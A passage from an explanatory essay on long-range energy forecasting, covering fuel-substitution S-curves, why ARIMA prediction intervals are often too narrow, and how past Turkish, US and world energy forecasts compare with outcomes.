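With more than two fuels, the shares cannot all follow such lines and still add up to 100 percent. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore let every fuel except one follow its own rising or falling line. The remaining fuel, the oldest still gaining share, gets whatever is left. Its share rises, levels off and begins to fall as newer fuels grow. Once its path is close enough to a new straight line in log-odds, it declines along that line, and the next-oldest fuel gets the remainder.

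Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that in world data from 1860 to 1974, a new fuel took about 100 years to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market. That is a drift of about 0.046 a year in log-odds, which would take a fuel from 20 to 50 percent in about thirty years. Wars, depressions and price jumps caused deviations, but the shares seemed to return to their trend lines afterwards.

To test the curves, they fitted them to data from 1900 to 1920 only and projected them fifty years ahead. The largest error they mention is about 7 percentage points, for natural gas, which had only 2 percent of the market in 1920. This is impressive for a period that included a depression and a world war. But they had worked out the rules for several fuels after seeing the later data, so it was not a true forecast.

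Their predictions for the years after 1979 were much less accurate. They expected coal to decline fairly quickly, gas to be the world's dominant fuel for the next fifty years, and solar energy to remain negligible over the same period. They also projected that oil would virtually disappear from the Netherlands by 1990 and from West Germany by 2000. They found this hard to believe themselves and asked what cars would run on. Cars in both countries still ran mainly on petrol and diesel in 2000.

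Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, compared a 1987 version of the model with data up to 2020 and concluded that it is "unquestionably no longer valid". Coal and gas had begun to deviate from the model's lines as early as the mid-1960s, and the gaps later widened. Only oil followed the model reasonably well, and it too had deviated for the last fifteen years. Modis estimates that in 2022 oil supplied 30 percent of world energy, coal 27 percent, gas 25 percent and solar 2 percent. The solar prediction was therefore close to right for more than forty years, although solar is now growing fast.

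Supporters of the model had generally expected the deviations to disappear. According to Modis, Stewart pointed out in 1989 that the curves were flattening, but work from the institute still used the unchanged model in 2002. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had considered the price rises of 1973 too weak to change the rates of substitution, but Smil argued in 2000 that many forces had begun to reshape the energy system after 1973.

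This disagreement is again a choice between a fixed trend and a random walk. A fixed S-curve is a fixed trend in log-odds, while the long-lasting deviations of coal and gas are evidence that shocks to shares can be permanent. The random walk gives a much wider forecast interval. For the fuel that grew from 10 to 20 percent, the thirty-year interval is 29 to 44 percent if the S-curve is known exactly and 80 percent of any deviation from it carries over each year. A random walk in log-odds, with its drift estimated from 30 changes, gives 11 to 72 percent.

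Modis kept the S-curves but changed the categories. He combined coal and oil, added a group for wind, solar, geothermal energy and biomass, and projected that coal and oil together, gas, and this renewable group would each supply around 30 percent of the world's energy by 2050. He chose groups whose past shares formed straight lines when plotted as log-odds, so the good fit is partly a result of the grouping. Earlier critics of the original model had combined oil with gas instead. Modis reports that his results differ significantly from those he published three years earlier because the data provider had restated its figures in exajoules.

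The slope for coal and oil comes from only eight yearly changes, between 2012 and 2020. If their combined share follows a random walk in log-odds, error in that slope adds 3.75 times as much variance to a thirty-year forecast as all future shocks together. Modis gives a range for total energy use in 2050 but none for the shares, because he thinks their additional uncertainty is impossible to quantify reliably.

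## Why published intervals are often too narrow

The coverage of prediction intervals is the share of outcomes that fall inside them. For 95 percent intervals, it should be about 95 percent, but it is usually lower. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examines intervals for the 1,001 series of a large forecasting contest. They had roughly the right coverage for the data used to fit the models but missed future values far more often than they should have. For exponential smoothing, a family of methods that overlaps with ARIMA, R-bloggers reports that 95 percent intervals may contain only 71 to 87 percent of outcomes.

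### What the standard formula leaves out

Besides treating the coefficients as known, the standard ARIMA formula assumes that the analyst has chosen the right model, that the shocks are normal, and that the process will not change.

Chatfield thinks that error in the coefficients usually matters less than the other problems. He makes an exception for records of fewer than about 50 observations, especially when the model has many coefficients and the horizon is long. Many national energy forecasts fit that description, but the standard errors from R's basic ARIMA prediction function exclude uncertainty in the coefficients, according to its help page.

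In the invented country, these omissions together can more than halve the chance that a 95 percent interval contains the outcome. Suppose the analyst estimates the drift from 50 yearly changes but publishes a thirty-year interval that treats it as known. The interval then has an 88 percent chance of containing the outcome. If 30 percent of any deviation in growth also carries over to the next year and the analyst ignores this, the chance falls to about 75 percent. If average growth also changes permanently by 2 percentage points after ten years, it falls to about 41 percent.

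Intervals also become too narrow when the analyst uses the same data to choose the model and to fit it. An analyst typically tries several values of p, d and q, keeps the best-fitting combination and calculates the interval as if that model had been known from the start. This search favours models that fit random variation in the data, so the residuals are smaller than future errors will be. Chatfield reports that when he and Faraway fitted neural networks, which are very flexible, to a well-known series of airline data, the standard deviation of the one-step errors was about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. If the estimate of σ is half the true value, the coverage of a 95 percent interval falls to 67 percent. The effect should be smaller for an ARIMA model with two or three coefficients.

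The choice of model can add more uncertainty than all the shocks combined. Chatfield cites Draper's study of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20 percent of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future within a given model. A 95 percent interval that counts only this part is less than half as wide as it should be and would contain the actual value only about 62 percent of the time.

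Unusually large shocks are probably a smaller problem at long horizons. Under a normal distribution, a shock of four standard deviations is extremely rare, while a war or a financial crisis can produce one within a few decades of data. But the error in a thirty-year forecast is the sum of many shocks, and such sums tend to be closer to normal than the individual shocks.

### Simulations with known and unknown models

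Simulations can isolate these errors because the researcher knows the process that produced the data. In *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) studied the Holt-Winters method, which is equivalent to a seasonal ARIMA model. The method updates its estimates of the level, growth rate and seasonal pattern with each observation. They generated quarterly and monthly series from the method's own equations, so the model always had the correct form and only its coefficients were uncertain.

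They compared the usual formula, which treats the estimates as exact, with a Bayesian simulation. A Bayesian method gives each possible value of an unknown quantity a probability and updates it with the data. Here, the computer drew many plausible sets of coefficients and values of σ, simulated futures from each set, and took the range that contained the required share of them. Snyder and colleagues report coverage as a percentage of the stated level, so 100 is correct on average:

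| Data | Observations | Usual formula | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 68 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83 | 91 |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 76 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 90 | 95 |

These are averages over 90, 95 and 99 percent intervals. For the quarterly 95 percent intervals alone, they imply actual coverage of about 76 percent with the usual formula and 86 percent with the Bayesian simulation. The formula's score fell from 88 one quarter ahead to 78 eight quarters ahead. For monthly data, it fell at first, then returned to 88 at two years. Coverage hardly changed when Snyder and colleagues drew a fifth of the shocks from a distribution with a larger spread.

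Estimating seasonal patterns uses up much of the information in a short series, so a simple model of annual energy data should be less affected by having equally few observations. However, the study's longest horizon was only two years.

Choosing the model automatically can also make intervals too narrow, as Ellis found in a simulation on freerangestats.info. He generated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) process, fitted models to the first 90 observations and forecast the last 10. When he gave the software the correct p, d and q, coverage was only slightly below the stated 80 and 95 percent. When the software chose them, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further as the horizon grew. Ellis suspects that the choice of d is mainly responsible, because it determines the long-run trend.

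His test is easier than a national energy forecast. Its horizon was one ninth the length of the record, while a 30-year forecast from 50 years of data has a horizon three fifths the length of the record. The simulated series had no drift, and the model with known orders correctly left drift out, so the version of the test using that model had no drift error. The process that generated the data also stayed the same throughout.

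### Tests on 150 years of economic data

Forecasts decades ahead are rarely tested on real data because the tests need very long records. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 annual series of roughly 150 years each, covering ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They fitted each model to at least 48 years of data, forecast the series' average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, and then moved the starting point forward one year at a time.

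None of the series measures energy, but one of the models, independent yearly growth around a constant average, is the random walk with drift in logarithms. Lunsford and West tested it on variables that seem to return to an average, such as growth in output per person, population growth and inflation. The median coverage of their 68 percent intervals was:

| Model of yearly growth | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
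|---|---|---|---|
| Independent growth | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Growth with carry-over, AR(1) | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Growth as a random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |

Allowing growth to carry over from one year to the next corrected most of the problem at horizons of up to 25 years. At 25 years, the intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that assumed independent growth, but they scored no worse on a measure that penalises both width and misses. For output growth, productivity growth and share returns, which have little carry-over, the model with independent growth did about as well at ten years.

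Treating growth as a random walk is equivalent to differencing the level twice. This typically made the 25-year intervals 14 times as wide as when growth was treated as independent over time. These intervals were too wide, because nearly all outcomes fell inside them, while a 68 percent interval should contain about 68 percent of outcomes.

Coverage also varied widely between series around these medians. At 25 years, a quarter of the series had coverage below 53 percent, even with carry-over. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each series contains at most four separate 25-year periods and two 50-year periods. Lunsford and West chose 68 percent intervals because testing 95 percent intervals would need even longer records. They found no model with reliable coverage at 50 years.

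### Two breaks in US electricity demand

US electricity use rose from 290 TWh in 1950 to 3,810 TWh in 2005, according to rounded official figures. It barely grew over the next fifteen years, reaching 3,860 TWh in 2020, then rose to about 4,200 TWh in 2025, the latest full year. Data centres account for part of the recent growth.

The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) shows that total energy use has also been fairly flat since the mid-2000s. It attributes the slower growth than projected to new efficiency rules, weak growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and a shift towards activities that use less energy. A model fitted in 2005 to past consumption could not have predicted any of these.

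The table shows what a random walk with drift in logarithms would have forecast at the end of each phase. Its intervals account for error in estimating both the drift and σ, so they are wider than those from the standard formula.

| Data used | Average growth | σ | Year forecast | Central forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2005 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 2025 | 9,700 TWh | 6,700–14,000 TWh |
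| 1990–2005 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2025 | 5,600 TWh | 4,700–6,800 TWh |
| 2005–2020 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2050 | 3,900 TWh | 2,600–6,000 TWh |
| 2005–2025 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 2050 | 4,700 TWh | 3,400–6,600 TWh |
| 2020–2025 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2050 | 6,400 TWh | 3,500–11,600 TWh |

Actual use in 2025 was below both intervals estimated from data ending in 2005. A forecast based on the full record would have been far too high, because growth had been slowing since the 1970s. Starting the data in 1990 removes most of that error, but actual use is still 11 percent below the lower limit. Growth was unusually steady from 1990 to 2005, which made σ small and the interval narrow.

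The break after 2020 has not yet pushed consumption outside the forecast interval. The model fitted to the plateau gives an interval of about 3,400 to 4,300 TWh for 2025, which contains the actual figure. If consumption keeps growing by 1.7 percent a year, it will stay inside that model's interval until the mid-2030s. An interval can therefore look reliable for many years after the growth rate has changed.

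The last row of the table uses only five yearly changes, far too few for a thirty-year forecast, and starts from the pandemic low. Starting from 2019 instead lowers average growth to about 1.0 percent and the central forecast for 2050 to about 5,400 TWh. Whether to base the forecast on the plateau or the recent rise depends on how long data centres and other new uses will keep growing, which we cannot tell from past total consumption.

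Breaks in individual fuels can be even larger. Nystrom (2025), in *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook*, reports that US coal-fired generation fell from 1,991 TWh in 2006 to 644 TWh in 2024, while domestic gas production doubled.

### Resampling past shocks

Bootstrap intervals use the model's past errors instead of assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. The analyst fits a model, collects its residuals and draws from them at random to simulate a possible future. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the simulated values form the interval. Some versions also re-estimate the coefficients on simulated histories so that the interval accounts for estimation error.

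Bootstrapping assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones and that the fitted model is correct. It can reproduce lopsided or unusually large shocks only if the record contains similar ones, and a sample of 50 residuals may not include a major crisis. Chatfield mentions a case where bootstrap intervals for growth curves were "far too narrow", and he suspects that researchers tend not to publish such failures.

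Another approach is to calculate average growth over every past period of m years and use the spread of those averages as the interval for average growth over the next m years. This requires no ARIMA model, but it assumes that past and future periods are alike. It also needs a record much longer than m years, and national energy records are too short for that when m is thirty.

Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, tested 90 percent intervals on simulated series of 260 observations, with a horizon half as long. The intervals contained only 48 percent of outcomes when the effects of shocks faded quickly, and 37 percent when they faded very slowly. They then joined randomly chosen blocks of the record into many artificial histories and smoothed the resulting distribution of averages, which raised coverage to 78 and 58 percent respectively.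 Karmakar, Chudý and Wu (2021), in *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates*, again found that the uncorrected method failed when the horizon was long relative to the record, and used a similar correction to forecast hourly electricity prices up to 17 weeks ahead.

### Intervals designed for long horizons

A Bayesian interval can include uncertainty about the coefficients, σ and the choice among several models. Its coverage is correct on average if the prior probabilities, those assigned before seeing the data, are right, but it can be too low for a particular process. A short record contains little information about long-run behaviour, so the prior strongly influences the interval.

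Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, address this weakness by using only the slow movements in the data to forecast average growth over a long period. They reduce the record to its average and twelve numbers that measure how closely it follows slow waves of different lengths. Year-to-year movements therefore don't determine the estimate of long-run uncertainty.

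One method for calculating long-range intervals uses a model of growth in which shocks can fade quickly, fade slowly or last forever, and average growth can drift over time. The forecaster first calculates a Bayesian interval, then widens it where necessary so that, in large samples, coverage is at least the stated level for every pattern the model allows.

For US output per person, with data from 1947 to 2014, the Bayesian 90 percent interval for average growth over the next 25 years is 0.7 to 3.0 percent a year. The widened interval is −0.3 to 3.0 percent, which moves the lower limit for the level after 25 years from 19 percent above the starting point to 7 percent below it. The widened interval includes a long slowdown to which the simpler calculation gives a very low probability.

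Müller and Watson tested the method on simulated series with random breaks, using 65 years of data and a forecast horizon half as long. When average growth shifted from time to time, the widened 90 percent intervals covered the outcome 90 to 94 percent of the time. Coverage fell to between 79 and 87 percent in a model of inflation in which the size of the shocks changed. Even in the simulations with the largest shifts in growth, half of the series ended with average growth within 0.75 percentage points of where it started. US electricity growth slowed by much more after 2005, from 2.0 to 0.1 percent a year.

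Chudý and colleagues compared several methods on daily financial data, using 260 days to forecast the average of the next 130. The ARIMA-type models in their comparison allow a fractional d and shocks whose size changes over time. The 90 percent intervals had the following coverage:

| Method | Share returns | Squared share returns | Treasury bill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA-type model, standard formula | 69% | 44% | 36% |
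| ARIMA-type model, bootstrap | 63% | 52% | 46% |
| Müller and Watson, widened | 96% | 86% | 72% |
| Chudý and colleagues, adjusted averages | 82% | 87% | 76% |

The bootstrap in this test held the coefficients fixed, so it corrected only the distribution of the shocks. This correction was not enough, and it made coverage worse for share returns. Both long-run methods did much better on all three series. Müller and Watson's test on Treasury bill rates, over nearly the same years, gave a coverage of 85 percent, compared with 72 percent here, so coverage also depends on how the test is set up.

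Chudý and colleagues had to decide in advance how persistent each series was. They differenced the Treasury bill rate once, used d = 0.5 for squared returns and did not difference returns. An energy analyst would have to make the same choice with a much shorter record.

The long-run methods can also give very different intervals. For the same data on US output per person, Chudý and colleagues' 90 percent interval for average growth over 25 years is −3.0 to 6.6 percent a year, almost three times as wide as Müller and Watson's. At the limits of the wider interval, output per person would fall by about half or become five times as large. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that shocks to growth fade slowly.

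### Breaks without a precedent

All these methods can allow for breaks of a kind that has occurred before or that the analyst has included in the model. But the record contains no information about the size of an unprecedented break and very little about its probability. Müller and Watson acknowledge that "post-sample breaks of arbitrary size can undermine any attempt at prediction".

Suppose a kind of break is equally likely every year and does not appear in a 50-year record. At the 95 percent confidence level, the data are compatible with any yearly probability up to 5.8 percent. The chance of at least one such break in the next 30 years could then be anything from almost zero to 83 percent. A more advanced statistical method cannot narrow this range without information from outside the record.

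A break can also make an interval too wide. Müller and Watson use US output data for 1901 to 1946 to calculate a 67 percent interval for average growth over the next 46 years. The interval is 0.1 to 3.7 percent, and actual growth was 2.1 percent. The same formula would have given 1.3 to 2.4 percent with the much smaller fluctuations that followed the war, but a forecaster in 1946 could not have known that fluctuations would shrink so much.

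One response is to publish narrower intervals with a lower stated probability. According to Chatfield, Granger recommended 50 percent intervals because their coverage is less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions. But Chatfield considers it undesirable to give users a range that has an even chance of missing the outcome. For someone deciding how much generating capacity to build, the outcomes outside that range are likely to include the most costly ones.

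A forecaster can instead add an explicit judgement about breaks. For the invented country, with drift estimated from 50 changes, the thirty-year interval is 0.67 to 1.50 times the central forecast. If there is also a 10 percent chance that growth changes permanently by 2 percentage points after ten years, with a rise and a fall equally likely, the interval widens to 0.61 to 1.63. With a 30 percent chance, it widens to 0.54 to 1.84. The data cannot show which of these probabilities is right, but if the forecaster states the assumption, readers can replace it with their own.

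## How ARIMA energy forecasts have turned out

In the 2000s, researchers published several ARIMA forecasts of Turkish energy, and most of the target years have now passed. The most detailed is Erdogdu's forecast of net electricity consumption up to 2014, which used data from 1923 to 2004.

### Turkish electricity from 2005 to 2014

Erdogdu forecast that consumption would be 160,090 GWh in 2014. The two official scenarios of the time were 215,073 and 256,644 GWh after he converted them from gross to net. He concluded that official projections "highly overestimate" demand and could endanger the electricity market.

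*A Time Series Analysis* (Meric, 2019) reports data on Turkey's actual electricity use from TEİAŞ, the Turkish grid operator. Gross demand in 2014 was 257,220 GWh, of which 49,845 GWh went to grid losses and the power stations' own use, leaving net consumption of 207,375 GWh. The United Nations energy yearbook gives 205,442 GWh for final consumption, about 1 percent less.

The table compares the forecasts with net consumption from the TEİAŞ data, in GWh:

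| Year | Actual | Erdogdu | Lower official | Higher official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 155,135 | 138,134 (−11%) | 140,053 (−10%) | 148,174 (−4%) |
| 2008 | 161,948 | 146,365 (−10%) | 148,933 (−8%) | 160,373 (−1%) |
| 2009 | 156,894 | 145,144 (−7%) | 158,374 (+1%) | 173,660 (+11%) |
| 2010 | 172,051 | 155,667 (−10%) | 168,412 (−2%) | 188,050 (+9%) |
| 2011 | 186,100 | 156,010 (−16%) | 179,020 (−4%) | 203,574 (+9%) |
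| 2012 | 194,923 | 158,150 (−19%) | 190,327 (−2%) | 220,280 (+13%) |
| 2013 | 198,045 | 169,210 (−15%) | 202,332 (+2%) | 237,840 (+20%) |
| 2014 | 207,375 | 160,090 (−23%) | 215,073 (+4%) | 256,644 (+24%) |

Erdogdu was right that the higher scenario was too high, but by 2014 his own forecast was too low by almost as much. The lower scenario was much closer than either. Consumption grew by an average of 5.9 percent a year from 2004 to 2014, compared with 3.3 percent in his forecast and 6.3 percent in the lower scenario.

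The lower scenario's accuracy was also partly luck. Consumption was 9 percent above it in 2008, before the 2009 recession closed the gap. Erdogdu's conversion from gross demand to consumption also helped, because he assumed that losses and own use would take 22.3 percent of gross demand, but by 2014 they took only 19.4 percent. In gross terms, the lower scenario was 8 percent too high in 2014.

Meric writes that Erdogdu's model "fitted very well" over these years and uses the same specification to forecast demand to 2028. But Meric's own table of gross demand and losses implies a 23 percent shortfall after ten years, which is hard to reconcile with that judgement.

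### Warning signs in Erdogdu's forecast

The forecast path was implausible from the start. It rises by 10.9 percent in 2005, falls by 0.8 percent in 2009, rises by 7.0 percent in 2013 and falls by 5.4 percent in 2014. These swings come from the model's long lags, which repeat old disturbances. Turkish consumption rose by about 7,100 GWh in 2000 and fell by 1,226 GWh in the recession of 2001, so the yearly change dropped by about 8,300 GWh. The model's coefficient at a lag of four years is −0.62, which turns that drop into an extra 5,200 GWh of growth in 2005, about 40 percent of the rise forecast for that year. Demand had already recovered by 2003, so there was no economic reason to expect a second recovery in 2005.

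Erdogdu's model was already underestimating growth in consumption before the real forecast began. He tested it on the years 2000 to 2004, which he had also used to fit it, and the average error was 2.2 percent. He listed the errors without their signs, which hides that the forecast went from 4.2 percent too high in 2001 to 3.5 percent too low in 2004. Between those two years, consumption rose by 19,491 GWh and the forecast by only 11,299 GWh.

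A prediction interval would have made the disagreement with the official projections look much less decisive. Growth rates from 2000 to 2004 had a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points. If yearly shocks were that large, even a random walk with a known drift would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 126,000 to 203,000 GWh around Erdogdu's forecast for 2014. The actual figure is just above that range, and the lower official scenario is 6 percent above it. Twice-differenced models such as his usually have much wider intervals at this horizon.

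His forecast was also low because he modelled consumption in GWh rather than in logarithms, which he had used for his model of prices and incomes. A straight-line forecast from the 2000 to 2004 figures gives about 162,200 GWh for 2014, almost the same as his. A logarithmic forecast gives about 178,500 GWh, which is still 14 percent too low.

A longer record would not have solved the problem by itself. Net consumption was about 2,400 GWh in 1960, and extending the average growth in log consumption since then gives about 282,000 GWh for 2014, which is 36 percent too high. Growth had been slowing for decades, so the forecast depended heavily on how much of the early period the analyst included.

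Erdogdu left income out because he had estimated that it had little effect on demand. Figures from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, imply that Turkish income per person rose by 34 percent between 2000 and 2010. Net electricity use per person rose by 61 percent. Erdogdu's long-run estimate, a 0.41 percent rise in demand for each 1 percent rise in income, would explain only a 13 percent increase. Meric's estimate of 1.1 percent would explain a 39 percent increase. Urbanisation and prices also affect demand, so none of these figures isolates the effect of income, but they suggest that Erdogdu's reason for leaving it out was weaker than he thought.

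### Electricity use per person in 2010

An older and simpler model was more accurate. Bakirtas and Bildirici (2000), in *An econometric analysis of electricity demand in Turkey*, fitted an ARMA(1,1) model, which is an ARIMA model without differencing, to the logarithm of electricity consumption per person from 1963 to 1996. They forecast 2,222 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person for 2010. Actual net consumption that year was 172,051 GWh, or 2,334 kWh per person using the IAEA's population figure of 73.7 million, so the forecast was 5 percent too low after 14 years.

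Their short check was also fairer than Erdogdu's, because they compared their forecasts for 1997 to 1999 with data they had not used to estimate the coefficients. The average error was 2.1 percent. For 2010, their forecast of consumption per person was closer to the actual figure than Erdogdu's forecast of the total, although his data ended eight years later. The comparison favours them somewhat, because forecasting consumption per person does not require predicting population.

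However, their model's long-run forecasts are implausible. The model has no differencing, so its forecasts approach a fixed average, which they estimate as 9.755 in logarithms, or about 17,200 kWh per person. That is more than twelve times Turkish consumption per person in 1999 and more than the United States uses per person. The standard error of this average is about 1.9 in logarithms, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 400 to 700,000 kWh.

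The forecast for 2010 worked because consumption in the model approaches its average slowly. The autoregressive coefficient is 0.981, so the gap between the logarithm of consumption and its average shrinks by 1.9 percent a year. Forecast growth was about 5 percent a year at first and 4 percent by 2010, close to actual growth. The same equation would put consumption at about 6,700 kWh per person in 2050, three times its forecast for 2010. Bakirtas and Bildirici advise readers to interpret the forecasts with care because the coefficient is close to one.

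### Primary energy and domestic fuels

Ediger and Akar (2007), in *ARIMA forecasting of primary energy demand by fuel in Turkey*, forecast Turkey's primary energy demand from 2005 to 2020, in total and for each fuel. They expected growth to slow for the total and for every source except wood and animal and plant remains, whose use would shrink. They suggested that Turkey's energy intensity (energy used per unit of output) might peak in the coming decades. They judged the forecast of total demand more reliable than the sum of the forecasts for individual fuels.

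Growth in the total may not have slowed. Adding domestic production and net imports in the IAEA tables gives about 0.79 exajoules (EJ) for 1970, 2.27 EJ for 1990 and 3.87 EJ for 2005. Meric cites a government figure for 2018 that converts to about 6.2 EJ. Growth from 2005 to 2018 therefore averaged about 3.7 percent a year, slower than the 4.6 percent average from 1970 to 2005 but almost the same as the 3.6 percent from 1990 to 2005. Meric writes that Ediger and Akar's forecasts nearly matched the ministry's for 2006 and 2007, but that their long-term forecasts were too low.

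A prediction that growth will slow is a weak test of a model because many outcomes would confirm it. Starting from 3.87 EJ in 2005, growth of 1 percent a year gives 4.5 EJ in 2020, and growth of 3.5 percent gives 6.5 EJ. Both would count as a slowdown, but the higher rate would require far more power stations and pipelines.

A related forecast of fuel production was more specific and did badly. *Forecasting production of fossil fuel sources in Turkey* combined regression and ARIMA models of output from 1950 to 2003 with information on reserves. It concluded that Turkish fossil fuel production had already peaked, and forecast that production would end in 2019 for hard coal, 2024 for natural gas and 2029 for oil.

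Turkey still mines hard coal, and its gas production has risen sharply since the Sakarya field in the Black Sea opened in 2023. Production also exceeded its supposed peak. In the IAEA tables, production of solid fuels, oil and gas rose from 0.94 EJ in 2000 to 1.07 EJ in 2010, higher than in any earlier year listed. Nearly all of the increase came from solid fuels, mostly coal. A model of past production cannot predict a new gas field, and output may fall only because mining has become temporarily less profitable.

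### When forecasts agree with each other

Meric fitted a new ARIMA(3,2,2) model to net electricity consumption from 1923 to 2018. Its forecasts are very close to the energy ministry's reference scenario when that scenario is converted to net consumption. They differ by 2 GWh in 2024 and by 583 GWh in 2028, when both are about 368,000 GWh.

This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because one of the five models the ministry combines is an ARIMA model. Both forecasts also start from similar data and extend a long period of growth, so both are likely to be too high if growth slows.

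Growth did slow soon afterwards. Gross demand was 303 TWh in 2018, and *Electricity Demand Forecasting Methods Used in Turkey* (Taşkıran, 2021) puts it at about 304 TWh around 2020. If losses and own use stayed at their 2017 share of 16.1 percent, net consumption was about 255 TWh. Meric had forecast 274 TWh for 2020, about 7 percent more. The pandemic, which nobody could have predicted from past electricity use, explains some of this error.

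Forecasts that agree over the first few years can also diverge later. *ARIMA Forecasting of Primary Energy Production and Consumption in Turkey* found that its short-term forecasts nearly matched the ministry's lower scenario and Erdogdu's forecasts, but that there were important differences from Erdogdu's at longer horizons.

### ARIMA against newer methods

Machine-learning methods can find complicated patterns that an ARIMA model misses, but they usually need many more observations than an annual energy series contains. *Benchmarking Statistical, Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Hybrid Forecasting Models* (2026) tests 13 types of model on renewables' share of the world's final energy, using data from 1990 to 2020. They include a persistence forecast, a random walk with drift, ARIMA, exponential smoothing, decision trees, several neural networks, and a new hybrid of exponential smoothing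 and a neural network.

The test fits each model to the early years, forecasts the next three, then extends the data and repeats the process, for five rounds. It tunes each model's settings as part of the procedure, and it trains the neural networks several times from different random starting points, because a single run can do unusually well by luck. It also uses statistical tests to check whether differences in accuracy are larger than chance would produce.

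Having only 31 yearly values limits what even a careful test can establish, and a model could easily come first by chance. Five rounds of three-year forecasts give 15 errors for each model, and errors from the same round tend to be similar. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, about four pairs would still appear to differ at the 5 percent level.

The three-year horizon matters even more for forecasts decades ahead. When the drift of a random walk is estimated from 25 yearly changes, error in that estimate adds 12 percent to the forecast variance at three years and 120 percent at thirty. A model that does well in this benchmark could therefore still be a poor choice for 2050.

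Earlier Turkish studies often used an easier comparison, the ministry's forecasts. Meric's literature review lists studies that used neural networks, fuzzy logic or grey models (a family of methods meant for short series) and reported smaller errors than the ministry's. But the ministry's forecasts were inaccurate for much of this period. Its 2008 forecast of gross demand in 2017, for example, was 32 percent too high, and Taşkıran finds errors of up to 85 percent in long-term official forecasts. A new method can be more accurate than forecasts like these without being more accurate than a random walk with drift.

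Taşkıran used an ARIMA model and a neural network to forecast Turkish demand from 2021 to 2030. The neural network used growth in the economy, population, exports and imports. Both methods gave forecasts far below the official ones. If demand turns out low, that will be evidence against the official growth assumptions, but it will do little to show whether the neural network was worth the extra data.

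The broadest comparison in Meric's review is a 2019 study by Steinbuks, which tested forecasts of electricity production in 106 developing countries with data from 1960 to 2012. Statistical models were considerably more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming a fixed growth rate or growth in proportion to national income. The most accurate models either forecast several series together or let the size of shocks change over time. The study provides much better evidence than a single country can, but it tested forecasts only one to ten years ahead.

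### How far the evidence goes

Erdogdu, Bakirtas and Bildirici, and Ediger and Akar all forecast the same economy over overlapping years, so the expired forecasts above are far from independent tests. The fast growth of the 2000s would have made almost any cautious extrapolation too low. In a country where demand levelled off, such as the United States after 2005, the same methods would have tended to overestimate it.

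The selection of cases may also be biased. Researchers publish many more forecasts than later evaluations, and the forecasts that are evaluated may be unusually good or bad. These cases therefore cannot be used to work out how often ARIMA forecasts of energy use miss by 20 percent or more. They show only that an error of that size can occur within ten years, even after a reassuring check.

These forecasts provide almost no evidence about prediction intervals. Erdogdu and Bakirtas and Bildirici published only central forecasts, with no range to compare with the outcome. An interval added afterwards, like the one for Erdogdu above, depends on assumptions those researchers did not make.

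### A world forecast for 2050

One forecast that does include intervals has not yet reached its target year. It puts world primary energy use in 2050 at 879 EJ, with a 95 percent interval of 748 to 1,010 EJ. It combines United Nations population projections with a random walk with drift, or ARIMA(0,1,0), for energy use per person. The data cover 1965 to 2021.

The model forecasts 90.6 gigajoules (GJ) per person in 2050, with an interval of 77.4 to 103.8. Since 2050 is 29 years after the last observation, the standard formula for a random walk gives

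1.96 × σ × √29 = 13.2 GJ

and therefore a yearly shock of σ = 1.25 GJ. That is about 1.7 percent of the 75.6 GJ per person that the forecast path implies for 2021. Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from energy use per person. The width of the combined interval implies that population adds only about 3 percent either way.

The published intervals for other years imply the same σ. For 2025, the half-width is 4.9 GJ, and dividing it by 1.96 × √4 again gives 1.25. The width therefore follows the square-root rule exactly, so the intervals account for future shocks but not for error in the estimated drift.

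With 56 yearly changes in the record, including the omitted drift error multiplies each interval's width by the square root of 1 + 29/56, or 1.23. The intervals widen to about 74 to 107 GJ for energy use per person and about 719 to 1,040 EJ for the world total.

If energy use per person stayed at its 2021 level, the world would use about 734 EJ in 2050. This is below the published interval, so three decades without growth in use per person would be very unlikely under that forecast. Under the wider interval, it would not be unusual. Neither interval allows for a lasting change in how energy use evolves, such as a faster switch to electric cars and heat pumps, which need less energy than the equipment they replace.

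Anyone checking this forecast later will need to count energy the same way as the original data. The Energy Institute has moved away from the substitution method, which lowers the world total, so even an accurate forecast could look too high compared with its new series.

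## How official long-range energy projections have turned out

Official agencies project energy use with models that contain far more detail than an ARIMA model, so their past errors are a useful benchmark for any other method. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has an unusually long record, with editions of its Annual Energy Outlook going back to 1982. Its central projection, the reference case, assumes that current laws stay in force and relies on outside assumptions about economic growth and oil prices.

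### Errors in the US outlooks

Successive editions projected more total energy use than occurred. For individual fuels, EIA's March 2026 review found that some projections were too high and others too low. Coal use fell faster than projected, especially after 2010, while oil and gas production grew faster, as did wind and solar generation. Nuclear generation stayed fairly close to the projections. Cheap shale gas caused several of these errors by raising gas production and displacing coal in power stations. In some years, gas production exceeded even the projection in an alternative case that assumed unusually plentiful supplies.

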